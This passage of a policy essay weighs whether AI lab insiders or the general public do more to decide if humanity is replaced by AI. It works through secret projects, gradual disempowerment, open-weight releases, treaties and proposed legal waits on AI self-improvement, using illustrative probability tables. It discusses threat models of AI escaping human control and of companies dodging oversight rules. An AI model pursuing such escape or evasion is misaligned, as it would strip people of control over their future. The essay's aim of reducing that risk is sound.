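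Voters can do very little once such a takeoff has begun, unless the people they elected already have the power to intervene. A state without competitive elections might act faster, since its leaders can order a company to stop without waiting for a legislature. But its leaders would first have to learn of the danger, and staff who fear punishment for reporting bad news may hide it. Such a state may therefore have a short A and a long S. Its public would matter mostly if the leaders feared unrest, which takes time to build.

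### Inside a secret government project

The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. More than 100,000 people worked on it, and few knew what it was for. Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. American voters could not object to the bomb because they did not know anyone was building it.

Two Manhattan Project physicists acted on their convictions. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, once he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the project went on without him. Klaus Fuchs, a committed communist, passed detailed designs to the Soviet Union, whose first nuclear test, in 1949, used a close copy of an American bomb. A successionist with sole access to an AI's weights would be in a position like Fuchs's, able to do something that colleagues could not undo, whereas someone who merely resigned in protest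 would probably achieve as little as Rotblat.

For the leaders of such a project, successionism may matter less than fear. An official who finds replacement horrifying could still press ahead because a rival country might build the AI first. The same fear makes secrecy seem reasonable to voters, who might approve of the project if they knew about it. Voters' main influence comes earlier, when they choose the head of government and decide how much secrecy to tolerate.

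A ruler who faces no elections escapes even that check. But such a ruler has more power to lose than almost anyone, and so has a strong selfish reason not to give it to an AI. This is some protection against a deliberate handover, but much less against a ruler who wrongly believes the AI is loyal.

### When replacement is slow

Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control without any takeover or sudden jump in AI ability. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread when people repeat them. If AI fills all these roles more cheaply, the institutions can keep running with much less reason to do what people want.

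The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money from AI labour can pay for lobbying that makes further automation easier. A government that lives on taxes from those companies depends less on its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. AI-generated news, entertainment and companionship can then make the new arrangement seem normal. Anyone who objects to one step looks unreasonable, because each step is small and usually brings a benefit.

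Public acceptance matters more here than in any other scenario, because ordinary people take part in so many of the decisions, including what to buy, whom to trust and whom to elect. Hardly any of them would need to be successionists, since people could also accept replacement out of resignation or convenience. Lab insiders still matter because they decide what kind of AI everyone else can buy, but a single insider can't cause this outcome by leaking a model.

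S + A < D is easy to satisfy at first, since the process is visible and takes decades. But A grows as people lose economic and political weight, and nobody announces when D has arrived. A majority that waits for clear proof of disempowerment might not get it until its votes no longer change anything.

People without competitive elections can still resist in other ways, such as strikes and protests. China dropped most of its strict Covid controls within weeks of protests in November 2022, although economic damage and a more infectious variant were also pushing it to change. Strikes and protests work because the state needs people to work and police to obey. If AI could replace both workers and police, the public could not turn to elections instead, so such a country would probably reach the point of no return sooner than a democracy.

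The bleakest estimate for this route is Andrew Critch's personal forecast from 2024. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems (AI with roughly human breadth) and die out as a result. He added 50% for extinction through industry that gradually comes to run without humans and kills them through pollution, resource depletion or war. The total is 85% by 2050. He placed 28 points of the first risk before 2030 and 80% of the second between 2030 and 2040, though he miscalculated that 80% as 44 points instead of 40.

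Those dates mark when extinction becomes unavoidable. Critch expected that the last deaths could come a decade or more later, so on his account most people living through D would not see anything final happen that year.

Critch attributes the additional 50% to successionism. This doesn't settle the argument in favour of the public, because his account concerns the people who build a fully automated economy as well as those who tolerate it. The builders would have to automate mines, factories and power stations until these could sustain one another with no human workers or customers. Many of these builders would be neither insiders, since they would have no access to a frontier model, nor ordinary members of the public. Critch also thinks that industry, through its products and lobbying, shapes events more than legislation alone does.

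Critch's proposed defence is to strengthen industries that exist to care for people, especially healthcare, and to help them keep their political influence. He has acted on this by running a health AI company. A critic asked how those industries could keep their influence without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that humans must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. His answer is honest but leaves most of the problem unsolved. His numbers are one informed person's judgement from two years before the evidence of late 2026, and he gives no calculation behind them.

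### When anyone can download the model

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and change. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so a few people can stop the process only before publication. After that, everyone with enough skill and computing power has the access that used to make someone an insider.

Persuasion is then almost useless. Suppose 100,000 people could set a dangerous open-weight model loose and one in 10,000 would (these numbers are also invented). That makes ten people on average. If a campaign against successionism halved the share, the average would fall to five, but the chance of at least one would fall only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

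This assumes that one attempt is enough. If escaping human control also takes a huge amount of computing power, or if defenders have stronger models, ten loners may fail. The public can pay for better defences through its government, but it has more influence over whether the law restricts publication. Insiders decide what to publish within that law. They are more likely to publish for commercial reasons, or because they believe in openness, than because they want humanity to end.

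A government without elections can ban the publication of model weights by decree, or it may encourage publication because free models undercut foreign companies that charge for theirs. A ban in one country does not affect weights published in another, so the most permissive government with a capable developer has more influence than any electorate.

### Under a verified agreement

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic has floated a similar-sounding proposal for a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mechanism would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had complied.

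Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under mutual inspection. The treaty followed years of mass protest against nuclear weapons in the West, though historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. An agreement on AI would have to survive many changes of government. In a democracy, that requires voters who still care after years in which nothing terrible has happened, since resignation among voters would be enough to let the agreement lapse.

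Insiders would matter here mainly as witnesses. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviets secretly expanded their programme. Western governments learned much of the truth from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. A successionist who knew of a hidden training run would presumably keep quiet, but a colleague who opposed replacement might expose it. A few brave opponents inside a lab could therefore matter more than a large share of sympathisers there.

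The agreement would depend on voters in countries with competitive elections and on leaders in countries without them. American voters could punish a president who abandoned it, but Chinese citizens could not vote against a leader who did the same, so their acceptance of replacement would matter less than their leaders'.

### The break-even probability

Reducing the five scenarios to two possible futures, one fast and closed and the other slow and open, makes it possible to calculate how likely the fast one has to be before insiders matter more. The figures are invented, and show how many percentage points a realistic shift toward accepting replacement would add to the risk of catastrophe:

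| Whose views shift | Fast, closed scenario | Slow, open scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 4 | 0.5 |
| The public | 0.5 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability of the fast, closed scenario, the two groups matter equally when:

4p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5p + 3(1 − p)

The two groups matter equally when p, the probability of the fast scenario, is 2.5/6, or about 42%. Insiders matter more if p is higher, and the public does if it is lower. The 2.5 is the public's lead in the slow scenario, and the 6 is that lead plus the insiders' lead of 3.5 in the fast one.

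The scenario requires a takeoff that is hidden as well as fast. Someone who is 60% confident of a fast takeoff, but thinks only half of such takeoffs would stay hidden, should give it a 30% probability. The example leaves out the other 30%, a fast takeoff that everyone can watch. In that case, the public's influence would depend almost entirely on whether somebody already had the authority to intervene.

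Other assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| What changes | New figure | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Shared controls halve insiders' effect in the fast scenario | 2 instead of 4 | 63% |
| Insiders also steer the slow scenario | 2 instead of 0.5 | 22% |
| The public's views barely move | 1 instead of 3 in the slow scenario | 13% |

The last row poses the biggest problem for the reply, because Americans' opposition to replacement looks fairly firm. A defender can answer that resignation could spread much faster than approval, which would restore the larger figure.

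The second row matters more if steering is the main danger, because in a slow takeoff a company's leaders may have decades to steer.

Critch gives loss of control 35 of his 85 points, or 41%, which is almost exactly the original break-even point. This match is a coincidence, not a reason to think the two groups matter about equally. A company could lose control slowly and in full view, and his figures cover only futures that end in extinction.

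### Rules made before a fast takeoff

The public's effect in a fast takeoff could be larger than 0.5 points, because years beforehand voters can support rules that will bind insiders during the takeoff.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says a law might include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait over time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

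The length makes a great difference. Imagine a takeoff in four rounds, in each of which a new model needs two weeks to build its successor:

| Wait before each round | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 8 weeks |
| 14 days | 16 weeks |
| 60 days | Nearly 10 months |
| 90 days | Nearly 14 months |

A 90-day rule would turn a fast takeoff into a fairly slow one, giving a government time to notice and perhaps a legislature time to act. It would therefore lower *p*, the probability of the fast, closed scenario. Someone who put *p* at 50% would think insiders mattered more. If the rule moved two-fifths of that probability to the slow, open scenario, *p* would fall to 30%, and the same person should then think the public mattered more.

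Early rules also change the effects within a fast takeoff. Suppose that wider public acceptance of replacement would cut the chance of such a law from 60% to 30%, and that the law would reduce the risk in a fast takeoff by 5 points. The public's shift would then add another 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points of risk, raising its effect in the fast scenario from 0.5 to 2 points and the break-even probability from 42% to 56%. If the law also halved the insiders' effect, a 60% chance of the law would reduce that effect from 4 points to an average of 2.8 and raise the break-even probability to 76%.

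Insiders deserve part of the credit for these rules. Amodei, an executive, is proposing limits on companies like his own, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement by more than 1,350 frontier AI employees calling for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development. Successionists would be unlikely to sign such a statement. But a company can abandon a voluntary wait whenever a rival gets ahead. A law would bind the rival too, but Congress has little reason to pass one if voters don't care.

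Companies could also easily evade the wait if nobody inspected them. A company could call a new model an update to an old one, or use the new model informally for research. Evaluators with access to the company's records could catch some of this if the company couldn't redact embarrassing information. A secret government project would probably be exempt, and the wait couldn't be enforced on a foreign lab.

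Such a law was becoming more likely at the end of 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders wanted an AI bill once they took over Congress in January, though the White House might resist. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the new Congress may have less than a year to pass a law and put it into effect before AI can replace the best human researchers.
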